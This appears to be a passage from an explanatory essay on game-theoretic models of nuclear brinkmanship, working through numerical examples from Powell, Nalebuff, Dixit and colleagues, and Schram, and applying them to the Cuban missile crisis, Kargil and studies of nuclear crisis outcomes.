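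The same thing happens in the single-move game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each side presses on just often enough to make the other indifferent between pressing on and backing down, so its chance of pressing on depends on the *other* side's C. If side B loses only 5 in a crash instead of 10, A's chance of pressing on rises from 10 to 20 percent, while B's stays at 10 percent. B's resolve rises from 18 to 33 percent, but its chance of winning falls from 9 to 8 percent, and its average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.2.

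Powell's 1988 paper also finds that reducing misperception can make a crisis more likely to end in disaster. In the bluffing example, suppose the challenger is timid but the defender puts the chance that it is bold at 60 percent. That is above the 53 percent threshold, so the defender concedes to every demand and there is no danger. If better intelligence lowers the estimate to 25 percent, which is closer to the truth, the defender sometimes resists, and the probability of disaster rises from zero to about 0.4 percent. If the defender learned for certain that the challenger was timid, the challenger would make no demand and the probability would fall back to zero.

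Powell's 2003 calculations show the same pattern. The risk is low when the balance of resolve seems clear, even if the common view of it is wrong, and highest when the balance is in doubt. Low risk does not guarantee a good outcome, since the badly informed defender kept the peace by giving in to a bluff.

The 1988 paper also finds that giving a potential challenger more to lose by upsetting the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. Suppose that staying quiet is now worth 0.2 to the challenger in the bluffing example instead of zero. Timid leaders still bluff 30 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on the defender's payoffs and beliefs. The defender resists about 20 percent of demands instead of 25 percent, which offsets the added attraction of staying quiet.

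Powell also finds that crises are less likely over severe conflicts of interest than over milder ones, possibly because a defender who would lose a great deal by conceding is harder to bluff. If the defender's L rises from 1 to 2, it will resist unless it is at least 68 percent sure that the challenger is bold, and timid leaders cut their bluffing from 30 to 16 percent. The share of cases in which a demand meets resistance then falls from about 12 to 9 percent. But if the challenger's prize also doubles, the defender has to resist more often to discourage bluffing, and that share rises to about 15 percent. The example supports Powell's result only when the added severity falls mainly on the defender.

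### How much depends on the way the models are built

All these equilibria rely on players who choose at random. The defender in the example resists one demand in four because that rate leaves a timid challenger indifferent, but the defender's own payoffs don't favour one in four over one in three. Few presidents would decide a nuclear crisis this way. The usual defence is that defenders may differ in small ways that challengers cannot see, so that about a quarter resist, each for definite reasons. That makes random choice easier to accept, but the surprising results still depend on each side being almost exactly balanced between two options.

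They also depend on the danger rising in large steps and on there being few possible levels of resolve. The 1990 book allows each state only two levels and limits a crisis to three rounds. In the bluffing example, a leader whose resolve rises from 5 to 9.5 percent behaves no differently once the defender resists, because the next step still carries a 10 percent risk. In the 2003 model the danger rises smoothly, so a slightly more resolute state holds on slightly longer. In 2003 Powell described brinkmanship as "fundamentally a contest of resolve", a description he had called misleading fifteen years earlier.

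The two positions are closer than they sound. Even in the 2003 model, a state holds out longer if its rival thinks the state is tough, and gives up sooner if it thinks the rival is tough. A less resolute state with a reputation for toughness can therefore still beat a more resolute one. But greater resolve can no longer make a state press less hard when beliefs are unchanged.

Powell compares this version to an auction in which the two states bid amounts of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both run the risk that the lower bidder was willing to accept, because the crisis ends when the lower bidder quits. If one state will accept a 3 percent risk and the other 2 percent, both run a 2 percent risk. Because the loser runs this risk too, a state that is sure of being outbid does not bid at all.

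If states choose amounts of risk in this way, the speed at which danger builds up should not change the total risk they run, because leaders quit sooner when danger builds up faster. Nalebuff (1986) showed this in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* and called it the neutrality of escalation.

The speed of a crisis does not change the total risk each side will accept, because when danger rises faster, rivals also give way faster. With the usual values, winning is 2 better than conceding and disaster is 9 worse, so holding on for another moment is worthwhile as long as the rival is at least 4.5 times as likely to give way in that moment as disaster is to happen. If the danger per day doubles, holding on is worthwhile only if rivals also give way twice as fast, and in the new equilibrium they do. A crisis that would have built up a 2 percent risk over ten days then builds it up in five.

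Neutrality fails when each step adds a large risk. If all the risks in the bluffing example double, the challenger's escalation carries a 20 percent risk instead of 10, which is more than even a bold leader will accept. The defender can foresee this and resists every demand, so nobody makes one. Doubling the risks therefore prevents the crisis, whereas in Nalebuff's setting it would only shorten it.

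Several other assumptions stand behind neutrality:

- Waiting itself costs nothing. If a blockade hurts trade every day, leaders care about time as well as risk.
- W, L and C stay the same throughout the crisis.
- Neither side can speed up or slow down the danger, and each only decides when to quit. Powell says that allowing states to influence the pace would complicate the mathematics enormously.
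- Military strength has no effect, an omission that Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, says is largely a matter of assumption.
- Both sides know how fast the danger is rising.

Hotlines and careful checks on orders make each day of a crisis safer, but if the assumptions hold, leaders who know this will hold out longer, and the total risk will be the same as before. This doesn't count against such measures when leaders misjudge the danger. If Kennedy was right to put the chance of war over Cuba at one in five, a leader who trusted Ellsberg's estimate of at most one in a hundred would have accepted at least twenty times as much risk as he intended.

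## Standoffs in which the danger grows every day

Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis as a standoff in which the risk of disaster rises for as long as neither side concedes. The model has thirteen steps, one for each day from October 16 to October 28, 1962. On each day, Kennedy and Khrushchev choose at the same time whether to concede or defy. Both know W, L and every day's risk in advance. Each also knows his own C, but knows only that his rival's is between 0 and 10.

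In equilibrium, each day has a threshold, and a leader concedes on that day if his C is above it. The thresholds fall as the daily risk rises and the more fearful rivals drop out. One finds the thresholds by working backward from the last day, when the game is sure to end.

### A standoff of two days

Suppose the crisis lasts at most two days, with W = L = 1. If both sides defy, the risk of disaster is 20 percent on the first day and 100 percent on the second. Call the two thresholds C₁ and C₂.

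Let k be the chance that the rival defies on the second day. A leader who concedes loses 1 only if the rival defies, so his average payoff is −k. A leader who defies gets (1 − k) − kC on average. The two payoffs are equal when C = 1/k, so the second-day threshold is C₂ = 1/k. For example, a leader facing a rival who defies 40 percent of the time should concede if his C is above 2.5. A rival still in the standoff has a C between 0 and C₁ and defies if it is below C₂, so k = C₂/C₁. Substituting this into C₂ = 1/k gives C₁ = C₂².

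On the first day, consider a leader whose C is exactly C₁. If he defies now he will concede tomorrow, because the threshold will have dropped below his C. The chance that his rival defies today is C₁/10. Conceding today therefore costs him C₁/10 on average. Defying wins him 1 if the rival concedes. If the rival defies, he has a 20 percent chance of losing C₁ and an 80 percent chance of reaching the second day, when conceding costs him C₂/C₁ on average. The two choices are worth the same when

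0.2 × C₁² + 0.8 × C₂ = 10.

Together the two equations give C₁ ≈ 6.3 and C₂ ≈ 2.5. About 37 percent of leaders concede on the first day, and 38 percent are willing to defy for one day only. The other 25 percent never concede. Of these, only the 10 percent of leaders with a C below 1 would rather have the war than concede, and the other 15 percent are betting that the rival will give way.

Both sides defy on the first day with a probability of 0.63², or 40 percent, which makes the chance of disaster that day 8 percent. The crisis reaches the second day 32 percent of the time. If it does, both sides defy with a probability of about 16 percent, which adds another 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, for a total of about 13 percent. These numbers come from applying the equations of Dixit and colleagues to a case they do not work out themselves.

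If the crisis lasted only for the second day, the threshold would be the square root of 10, about 3.2, and the chance of disaster would be 10 percent. Adding a less dangerous first day raises the total chance to 13 percent. If the first day's risk is 10 percent instead of 20, the total rises to 15 percent, because only 14 percent of leaders concede that day and more crises reach the second.

This fits poorly with the advice of Dixit and colleagues to start "small and safe" and raise the risk gradually. They reason that a leader who starts small has time to notice that he is losing control of events and to pull back. The advice may be good, but it does not follow from their equations, in which the risks are fixed in advance and a leader can pull back only by conceding.

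### What happened between October 16 and 28

Kennedy learned of the missile sites on October 16 and kept the discovery secret until his speech on October 22, mainly because the Soviets might have hurried to finish the sites if they had known. The blockade took effect on October 24. The Americans did not know that the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, had decided before Kennedy spoke not to let the crisis lead to war. Nor did they know that by October 25 it was willing to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, though it meant to "look around" for a better deal first.

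Dobbs (2008) reports in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* that, according to archives on both sides, Khrushchev had turned back the Soviet ships carrying missile parts more than a day before Kennedy thought a clash was imminent on October 24. By then the ships were over 500 miles from the American warships. In the popular version of the story, they sailed up to the blockade line that day and turned back at the last moment.

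Dobbs finds the real danger in events that neither leader ordered, many of them on Saturday, October 27. An American U-2 spy plane on a routine flight from Alaska to the North Pole strayed over the Soviet Union after the northern lights blinded its pilot. Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off in response. According to Dobbs's reconstruction, air force commanders took an hour and a half to tell McNamara. When Kennedy heard of the flight, he said there is "always some son of a bitch that doesn't get the word."

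Soviet leaders had similar trouble. Castro ordered his anti-aircraft crews to fire on American planes over Cuba and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. In the usual account of the submarine whose crew considered using a nuclear torpedo, three officers had to agree and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Dixit and colleagues also retell a later account by the historian Serhii Plokhy, in which the submarine had already surfaced when American planes dropped flares to light their photographs. The captain took this for an attack, ordered a dive and had the torpedo prepared. Arkhipov was still outside because a signal officer had got stuck in the tower with his searchlight, so he saw the American destroyer flash an apology. The captain then cancelled the order.

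Kennedy was also badly informed about the forces an invasion of Cuba would face. McNamara had told him that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians on the island. Dobbs reports that there were actually 43,000 Soviet troops, with 98 tactical nuclear warheads (smaller weapons meant for the battlefield).

By Saturday evening the Americans had planned an air strike for Monday, or Tuesday at the latest. Kennedy sent his brother Robert to offer the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, the promises about Cuba and Turkey. The American missiles would leave Turkey within four to five months, but that promise would be void if the Soviets mentioned it in public. The missiles were obsolete, and the Americans already wanted to replace them with a submarine. Kennedy also began preparing for a public exchange in case the secret one failed. On Sunday morning Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's decision to withdraw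 the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

The bargain doesn't fit neatly into a game in which each side either concedes or defies, because both leaders negotiated and gave something up. In the model, two sides can concede on the same day only by coincidence, and neither can make a partial concession.

### From the events to the numbers

For the full crisis, Dixit and colleagues set the daily risk at 1 percent on October 16, raise it to about Kennedy's estimate of 20 percent when the blockade began, and have it climb steeply on the last Friday and Saturday. They set it at 100 percent on Sunday because they reason that the American invasion plans would have gone ahead if Khrushchev had not conceded.

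With W = L = 1, their equation for a day with risk p can be written as

yesterday's threshold = p × (today's threshold)² + (1 − p) × tomorrow's threshold.

If the result is lower than today's threshold, nobody concedes today and yesterday's threshold equals today's. The model is solved by guessing a value for the final Sunday, calculating back to the beginning, and adjusting the guess until the starting value is 10.

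The table shows seven of the thirteen days. The fourth column multiplies the daily risk by the chance that both sides defy. The last column adds the danger of all the days still to come. It follows from the thresholds but is not among the reported results.

| October | Risk if both defy | Threshold for C | Risk that day, if the crisis gets that far | Risk from that morning to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
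| 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 1% | 16% |
| 20 | 6% | 5.9 | 4% | 21% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 7% | 27% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 13% | 35% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 30% | 47% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 46% | 57% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 71% | 71% |

Dixit and colleagues highlight the Saturday, when the risk for that day alone is close to 50 percent. They think this helps explain why McNamara, leaving the White House that evening, feared he might have seen his last sunset.

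Dixit and colleagues also put the cumulative risk of disaster over the whole crisis near 60 percent. That is hard to square with their thresholds, which imply that on the first morning the chance of the crisis ending in war is about 16 percent. Many leaders concede in the early days, when the danger is small. Even if no disaster happens, there is only about a one-in-four chance that both sides are still holding out at the end of October 21, so the crisis rarely reaches the very dangerous days at the end. A risk of nearly 60 percent is about right for two leaders who are still defying each other on the morning of the last Saturday. In the abstract of a 2019 version, Dixit and colleagues wrote that the probability "got as high as 60%", which fits the equations better.

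Dixit and colleagues call their inputs informed guesses and ask readers to treat the results as rough indicators. Some of the guesses look too high. In the model, two leaders drawn at random would still be in the standoff on Saturday morning, without a disaster, only about one time in 200. Dixit and colleagues infer that Kennedy and Khrushchev were unusually tough, which may be right. If the Soviets really decided to give way on October 22, Khrushchev's C was about 4.3, and the Americans never seriously considered accepting the missiles. But the crisis could also have lasted so long without a war because the daily risk was lower than they assumed, or because Khrushchev, who had already turned his ships around, was not fully defying Kennedy.

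The risk of 100 percent on Sunday is particularly doubtful, although the danger was serious. Dobbs thinks it conceivable that Khrushchev would have swallowed the humiliation of an American attack on Cuba. He thinks it equally conceivable that Khrushchev would have struck back in Berlin, or that Soviet officers in Cuba would have fired tactical nuclear weapons regardless of their orders from Moscow.

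A less important oddity is that the model lets Khrushchev concede from October 16, although he didn't know until October 22 that the Americans had found the missiles. Starting the game on October 22, with the same daily risks from then on, lowers the chance of disaster, as calculated at the start of the game, from 16 percent to 14 percent.

Other scholars doubt that game theory explains the crisis. Graham Allison concluded in a well-known 1971 study that it does not, pointing to military routines and quarrels within each government. Zagare (2014) reviewed earlier game-theoretic accounts and judged Schelling's inconsistent with the consensus interpretation of the crisis, in both its facts and its theory. Dixit and colleagues answer Allison by treating each government as a coalition of people with different aims and information. In this account, the routines and quarrels created the danger,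 because they left neither leader able to promise that nothing would go wrong. This is a persuasive description of October 27, but it doesn't show that the leaders were using the danger as the theory requires. Kennedy's preference for the mildest option available suggests that he was often trying to reduce it.

### Estimates of the risk by people who were there

*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) collects several estimates by members of Kennedy's circle. The table lists them alongside estimates by Ellsberg and by Paul Nitze, a senior defence official.

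| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Douglas Dillon, Treasury secretary | No real risk of a nuclear exchange |
| Ellsberg and his immediate superiors, at the time | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | 1 in 100 |
| Nitze | 1 in 10 |
| Kennedy, when the blockade began | 1 in 5 |
| Kennedy, as his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later quoted him | Between 1 in 3 and even |

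The highest of these numbers is hundreds of times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from wording, since Dillon was talking about a nuclear exchange and Kennedy about war. Hellman also warns that participants sometimes had reasons to understate the danger and sometimes to exaggerate it. He estimates that a crisis like this one has a greater than 10 percent chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, attributed the peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck", according to Nautilus' *Why Hasn’t the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet*.

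The people who gave low estimates were mostly judging how likely the Soviets were to concede. Ellsberg and his superiors reasoned that the United States had far more nuclear weapons, so any rational Khrushchev would have to back down. They were right about that, but their reasoning didn't cover what might go wrong before he did. In a passage from his 2017 book, which Milan reproduces in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Ellsberg wrote that the danger on the Saturday was greater than Nitze's one in ten. His reasons were the vote on the submarine and the poor aim of Cuban gunners on their first day of firing at real targets. No American knew all of this at the time, and some of it stayed unknown for forty years.

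Kennedy's figures also don't quite measure the risk that the model requires. A 20 percent chance of war presumably meant the chance that the whole crisis would end in war, allowing for the chance that one side would back down first. Dixit and colleagues use 20 percent as the risk of war on a single day if nobody backs down. With their inputs, the chance of war from the morning of October 24 onward is 35 percent, well above what Kennedy reportedly thought that day.

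### When leaders misjudge the danger

A more basic difficulty is that both leaders in the model know each day's risk exactly. Suppose that in the two-day example both believe the first day's risk is 1 percent when it is really 20 percent. No leader then concedes on the first day, however much he dreads war, because waiting seems to carry little risk. The total chance of disaster is 28 percent, compared with 13 percent when leaders know the true risk. If they instead believe the first day's risk is 50 percent, more than half of leaders concede at once and the total chance falls to 7 percent.

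A leader's mistake can work to his advantage. Suppose Khrushchev wrongly thinks the first day's risk is 1 percent and assumes that Kennedy agrees, while Kennedy knows both the true risk and Khrushchev's mistake. Kennedy can be certain that Khrushchev will not concede on the first day, so Kennedy concedes about 63 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when both leaders are well informed. The total chance of disaster is about 15 percent. Khrushchev's ignorance gives him much the same advantage that Nixon hoped to gain by pretending to be mad.

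Uncertainty about the daily risk also limits what we can infer about the leaders from the model. Someone who holds out for a week may not fear war much, or may not realise how likely it is. Dixit and colleagues infer from the length of the crisis that both sides were very hard-line, but add that both may have underestimated the risk until they saw from the near-collisions of the last two days how much control they had lost. Better information would probably have shortened the crisis if the leaders had misjudged the risk, but would not have if they were hard-line.

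In the models, leaders already know the risk, so they learn nothing about it from a day without disaster. Real leaders who are unsure of the risk may wrongly conclude after five quiet days that it was small all along, especially if they have not heard about a near miss.

### Reversing the danger

In the model, a concession ends the danger at once. Dixit and colleagues think that a real threatener must be able to "go into reverse" almost as fast once the rival complies. They suspect that this may have been a problem in the Cuban missile crisis. After Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, LeMay complained that the United States had lost and still urged an immediate attack.

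Kennedy restrained his generals, and much of the danger went away quickly because it came from armed forces operating close together on alert. Some of it lasted longer. Work on the missile sites continued for a few days after the announcement, the Soviets tried to keep their bombers in Cuba, and the United Nations had trouble verifying the withdrawal. Coleman writes in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* that on November 17, CIA director John McCone told Kennedy that the United States still had a "missiles in Cuba" problem, and pointed to at least four kinds of short-range Soviet missile. Hellman adds that Kennedy prolonged the crisis in a milder form for months after the public thought it was over.

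The settlement also affected later dangers. Dobbs reports that Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told an American official soon afterwards that "you will never get away with it again". Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years later, partly because of Cuba, and his successors built a vast force of intercontinental missiles to match the American one. The two countries never again confronted each other directly on the same scale, but the Soviet Union could now do far more damage if they did.

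## When fighting harder also raises the danger

An American air strike might have destroyed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which a blockade could not do, but it was also more likely to start a war. The models described so far capture only the danger. In them, a side can win only if its rival gives up, so adding another bomber or division only raises the risk of disaster.

Powell added military strength to the model in 2015. Bringing more force to a crisis makes a side more likely to win if events stay under control, but it also makes losing control more likely. *Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article on coercion in nuclear crises, calls this dilemma the "power-risk tradeoff". Speed has a similar double effect in the AI race models covered in the next section.

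### How much force to bring

In Powell's model, the challenger moves first and decides how much force to use, which creates some danger by itself. The defender can then raise the danger further, and the challenger either quits or stands firm. If nobody quits, the crisis ends in disaster or in a limited war, which the stronger side is more likely to win.

A small example, simpler than Powell's model, shows the trade-off. Suppose winning is worth W = 1 to the challenger, disaster costs it C = 10, and a failed attempt leaves it where it started. The amount of force the challenger uses determines p, its chance of winning if no disaster happens. Suppose the chance of disaster, r, is one tenth of p². The challenger's average payoff is then (1 − r)p − 10r.

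| Chance of winning (p) | Danger (r) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 1.6% | 0.23 |
| 47% | 2.2% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 3.6% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 6.4% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 10% | −0.10 |

The challenger does best to use enough force for about a 47 percent chance of winning. Using enough for 60 percent instead adds 13 points to the chance of winning and 1.4 points to the chance of disaster. Since disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, the added danger slightly outweighs the gain. A challenger with enough troops to be certain of victory would do better not to fight than to use them all.

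The challenger uses 47 percent of its force when it knows it has more resolve than the defender. A more resolute defender can respond by raising the danger until the challenger prefers to quit. Suppose the defender can multiply the danger by up to five. A challenger using 47 percent would then face a risk of up to 11 percent, but would quit if the risk rose above about 6.5 percent. If it uses only 24 percent, the danger starts at 0.6 percent and the defender can raise it to at most 2.9 percent, which the challenger is barely willing to accept. The challenger therefore uses about half as much force. The Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), a summary of a lecture Powell gave on the model, also describes the challenger keeping the crisis stable enough that nobody can outbid it.

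A challenger that is unsure which kind of defender it faces has to decide whether to gamble. In the example, a 10 percent chance that the defender is the more resolute one lowers the challenger's best choice from 47 to 43 percent. Once that chance passes about 13 percent, the challenger stops gambling and drops to 24 percent. Similarly, Powell's main result is that the challenger uses less force when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender.

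This is because, in the equations of Powell's appendix, a challenger that quits gains nothing but has already run the risk created by its own forces. The more likely it is to be outbid, the less an additional unit of force is worth to it, while the danger that unit adds stays the same. So even in a nuclear model, backing down may not remove all the danger. It cancels the risk the defender was threatening to add, but not the risk the challenger has already run by bringing its forces.

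Powell's result also reverses part of the earlier picture of brinkmanship. If both sides know who has more resolve, they still don't compete in risk-taking, but they may well fight a limited war. Uncertainty about resolve produces the dangerous crises. The challenger in the example who gambles on 43 percent creates a danger of 1.8 percent, and a resolute defender responds by raising it to nearly 6 percent. The challenger usually quits at that point, but not always, because less resolute defenders could otherwise win by bluffing with the same move.

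### The stability-instability paradox

Some Cold War strategists worried that making nuclear war less likely would make other wars more likely. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, gave the best-known version of this idea in 1965, arguing that the more stable the nuclear balance, the less stable peace becomes at lower levels of violence. If neither side expects a border fight to end in a nuclear exchange, neither has much reason to avoid one. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

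Powell's model has a version of it in which stability depends on how steeply the danger rises with force. The next table changes only that slope in the example and assumes the challenger is known to be the more resolute side.

| Danger at full force | Chance of winning the challenger chooses | Danger it creates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 88% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 100% | 2.0% |

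The challenger fights a smaller war when the slope is steep than when it is gentle. Powell therefore finds that a less stable balance makes conflict at high levels of violence less likely and conflict at low levels more likely.

Most of the apparent conflict with Snyder comes from wording. Snyder's "lower levels" cover everything short of all-out nuclear war, including a large conventional invasion. Both he and Powell argue that a safer nuclear balance weakens the restraint on conventional force. Powell adds that this restraint affects how large a war is as well as whether one happens, so nuclear danger keeps some wars small that would otherwise be large.

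The last column of the table is more worrying than the paradox itself. Halving the danger of full force from 20 to 10 percent nearly doubles the danger the challenger creates, because it uses twice as much force. In Nalebuff's model, changing the speed of escalation did not change the total risk. Here a safer environment raises the total risk until the challenger is using all its force, after which further safety lowers it. This result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating force to danger, though. If danger rose in proportion to force, the challenger would nearly always use all of its force or none.

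India and Pakistan are the usual test case. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces occupied positions near Kargil on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them, but it kept its air force on its own side of the line, as The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* recounts. India's restraint fits Powell's account, while the occupation fits Snyder's, since Pakistan seems to have counted on nuclear weapons to keep the war small.

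In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought again for four days, without contact, as Dawn's *India and Pakistan* (2025) puts it. This short war at a distance also fits both versions, as does almost any limited war between nuclear powers. To tell the versions apart, we would need to know how the same war would have gone with a more or less stable balance. The two countries also have different motives. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and wants any war to stay conventional, whereas Pakistan, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, may be tempted to manipulate the nuclear danger as an equaliser against a stronger enemy. Snyder's paradox does not address one side being weaker.

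### Wars that may escalate by accident

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) starts from the idea that danger depends on how long a war lasts, whereas Powell assumes that more force always means more danger. Every additional day of war brings more chances for a false alarm, a misread map, or an attack on communications that the other side needs to control its nuclear weapons. Wars between evenly matched armies tend to last longest. Adding troops can therefore raise the danger by bringing the weaker side closer to parity, or lower it by making the war one-sided.

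In the model, a defender chooses its conventional forces, and p is now the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger sees those forces and decides whether to try to take something both sides want. If it tries, the defender either fights or gives it up. If they fight, the war can end at any moment. It ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets the general pace, and in a nuclear exchange at a rate of n. Schram calls n the nuclear instability of the conflict, which is higher when commanders can launch on their own authority, when warning systems are unreliable, or when the fighting is close to nuclear sites. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates.

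One graph in the appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) uses α = 0.1 and n = 0.04. With these values, an evenly matched war has a 9 percent chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning, the nuclear risk is 3.5 percent, and the war is expected to last less than half as long.

To deter the challenger, the defender needs enough force for two things to be true. War must look bad to the challenger, and the defender must itself prefer fighting to giving way. Nuclear danger helps with the challenger because it makes war worse. It hurts with the defender for exactly the same reason. Schram gets two formulas for the smallest force that will do:

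- To put off the challenger, p must be at least αv/(c + nN), where v is what the prize is worth to the challenger, c its cost of fighting per unit of time and N its loss in a nuclear exchange.
- To keep the defender willing to fight, p must be at least 1 − αv/(c + nN), with the defender's own values of v, c and N.

The defender has to meet whichever requirement is higher. The table uses the costs and losses from the same graph, in which the defender values the prize at 18, and adds two possible challengers, one who values it at 12 and one at 3. Each entry is the smallest chance of winning that the defender needs to deter.

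| Chance that an evenly matched war turns nuclear | Challenger's prize is 12 | Challenger's prize is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 2% | 57% | 25% |
| 6% | 40% | 40% |
| 9% | 50% | 50% |

Against the eager challenger, a little nuclear danger replaces many of the troops the defender would otherwise need, so the defender can manage with half the chance of winning it would need without that danger. Once the danger passes 6 percent, the requirement rises again because the defender is now the reluctant one. Against the other challenger, the requirement rises throughout as the danger grows. That challenger would never risk much for the prize, so deterring it depends only on whether it believes the defender would fight. Nuclear danger makes the threat to fight less believable, so the defender needs more force to restore its credibility.

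Schram thinks both cases occurred in the Cold War. West Germany mattered a great deal to both alliances, and nuclear danger probably let the West defend it with smaller armies than it would otherwise have needed. Vietnam mattered less. Using small nuclear weapons there would have raised the chance of a nuclear war with another power, and the United States might then have been willing to go on fighting only with even more troops. Schram offers this as one of several possible reasons the United States did not use them. By this account, President Eisenhower's policy in the 1950s of relying on nuclear threats to save money on conventional forces could do so mainly where both sides cared most.

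More nuclear instability makes war less common in the model, but this is partly because defenders sometimes let the challenger have what it wants.

### Finishing quickly

If longer wars are more dangerous, a government that expects to fight has a reason to shorten the war, which can mean using more force or less. A defender that would have committed large forces commits even more to make the war one-sided, while a defender that would have committed small forces commits even less and loses sooner. Near parity, Schram gets no clear answer, because small changes in force there hardly alter the length of the war.

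In Powell's model, challengers always use less force when the nuclear danger is greater, so the two models make different predictions about cases like Hungary in 1956. Revolutionaries there had brought a new government to power, and American policy was to roll back Soviet influence in Eastern Europe. Thirty thousand Soviet troops moved on Budapest, and eight days later the revolution was over. When his son asked why the Americans had stayed out, Khrushchev answered that "everything happened so quickly that possibly they simply did not have time".

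Schram's other example is Kashmir in August 2019. India ended the special status of the part it governs, sent 40,000 to 45,000 more soldiers and police, bringing the total to about 100,000, and cut off telephones and the internet. When the opposition pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, to respond, he asked whether he should go to war with India.

Neither case is strong evidence. Schram concedes that there are many reasons to end a revolution quickly, and a government facing an uprising with no nuclear risk would also have sent overwhelming force. Nobody outside the Indian government has seen its deliberations. Schram could have made a better case by comparing the forces sent in two similar crises, one with much more nuclear danger than the other.

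The models also differ on how a defender can show that it is serious. In Powell's model, a defender does this by raising the nuclear danger, which hurts it only if war follows, so bluffers can do the same. To set itself apart, a resolute defender must sometimes fight. In Schram's model, it can buy more troops than a less resolute defender would pay for. This signal is believable without a war because the money is spent either way. Schram also raises a practical doubt about Powell's version, since a state could easily make a false claim that its weapons are on a hair trigger but would find it much harder to fake an army.

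Schram acknowledges three limits of the model. It does not cover the Cuban missile crisis, because the danger there arose without a war between the two sides. Only the defender can arm, and letting the challenger arm too would sometimes undermine the results. Neither side can stop a war once it has begun, so the model leaves out the decision to back down midway, which brinkmanship models were built to explain.

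### What the record of crises supports

Political scientists have used statistics to study whether nuclear weapons help states win crises. In a 2013 article, Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairs of opposing nuclear-armed states in crises. He found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength and for how states select themselves into crises. He also found some evidence that the side with more at stake tends to win.

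Kroenig's explanation, which belongs to brinkmanship theory, is that nuclear war would be unacceptable to both sides but slightly less terrible for the better-armed one, which can therefore hold out a little longer. In the formula for critical risk, a state whose C is 8 instead of 10 has a resolve of 22 percent instead of 18. The earlier models of uncertainty showed that such a small edge in resolve can be useless or even harmful.

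There are reasons to treat the finding with caution. It is based on only 52 pairs, which are not all independent because a crisis with several participants supplies more than one. The United States had the larger arsenal for much of the Cold War, so it is hard to separate the effect of warheads from everything else about the country. The result on stakes also looks fragile. Memos published by the Stanton Foundation include a summary of what seems to be an earlier draft, which covered 54 cases and found no support for the importance of stakes. The result for superiority held in both versions.

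Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in the same issue of the same journal, as the American think tank CNAS (2014) noted when comparing the two articles. They coded more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour, and found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to work than those by non-nuclear states. In the book chapter *Standoffs*, they explain that a target gives in if the threatener can take what it wants by force, or can hurt the target so badly that holding out isn't worth it. Nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and using them would have serious consequences for the threatener.

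The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they ask different questions. Kroenig compares larger with smaller arsenals when both sides have nuclear weapons. Most of the threats in the other data set were not between two nuclear powers. Having more warheads than a nuclear rival may help a country somewhat, even if having nuclear weapons does little to make its demands on other countries succeed.

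Success rates can also mislead because states choose what to demand, and a stronger state can demand more. Suppose one state asks a neighbour for a province, another asks for fishing rights, and each succeeds three times in ten. Their success rates are identical, but the first state has gained more from its strength. A post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva makes this argument against measuring nuclear leverage by success rates, and it would apply equally to tanks. The argument doesn't show that nuclear weapons help, but it does mean that equal success rates are weak evidence that they don't.

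The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald suspect that the statistical results conflict because they average over crises that work differently. They sort crises by whether either side could gain much by using nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Little to gain from striking first** | Stability-instability: conventional strength decides. Example: the standoff between India and China at Doklam, 2017 | Brinkmanship: resolve decides. Example: Cuba, 1962 |
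| **Much to gain from striking first** | Staircase: leaders climb step by step on purpose, and both kinds of strength matter. Example: Kargil, 1999 | Firestorm: nuclear strength decides, and the danger is greatest. Example: a possible American crisis with North Korea |

If they are right, Schelling's logic describes only one of the four kinds of crisis. A larger arsenal would help in a firestorm and in some staircase crises, but not in the other two kinds. Governments are also more willing to enter safe crises, so data sets probably contain many crises in which nuclear weapons played almost no part. Pooling all the crises would produce the weak and contradictory results that scholars have found.

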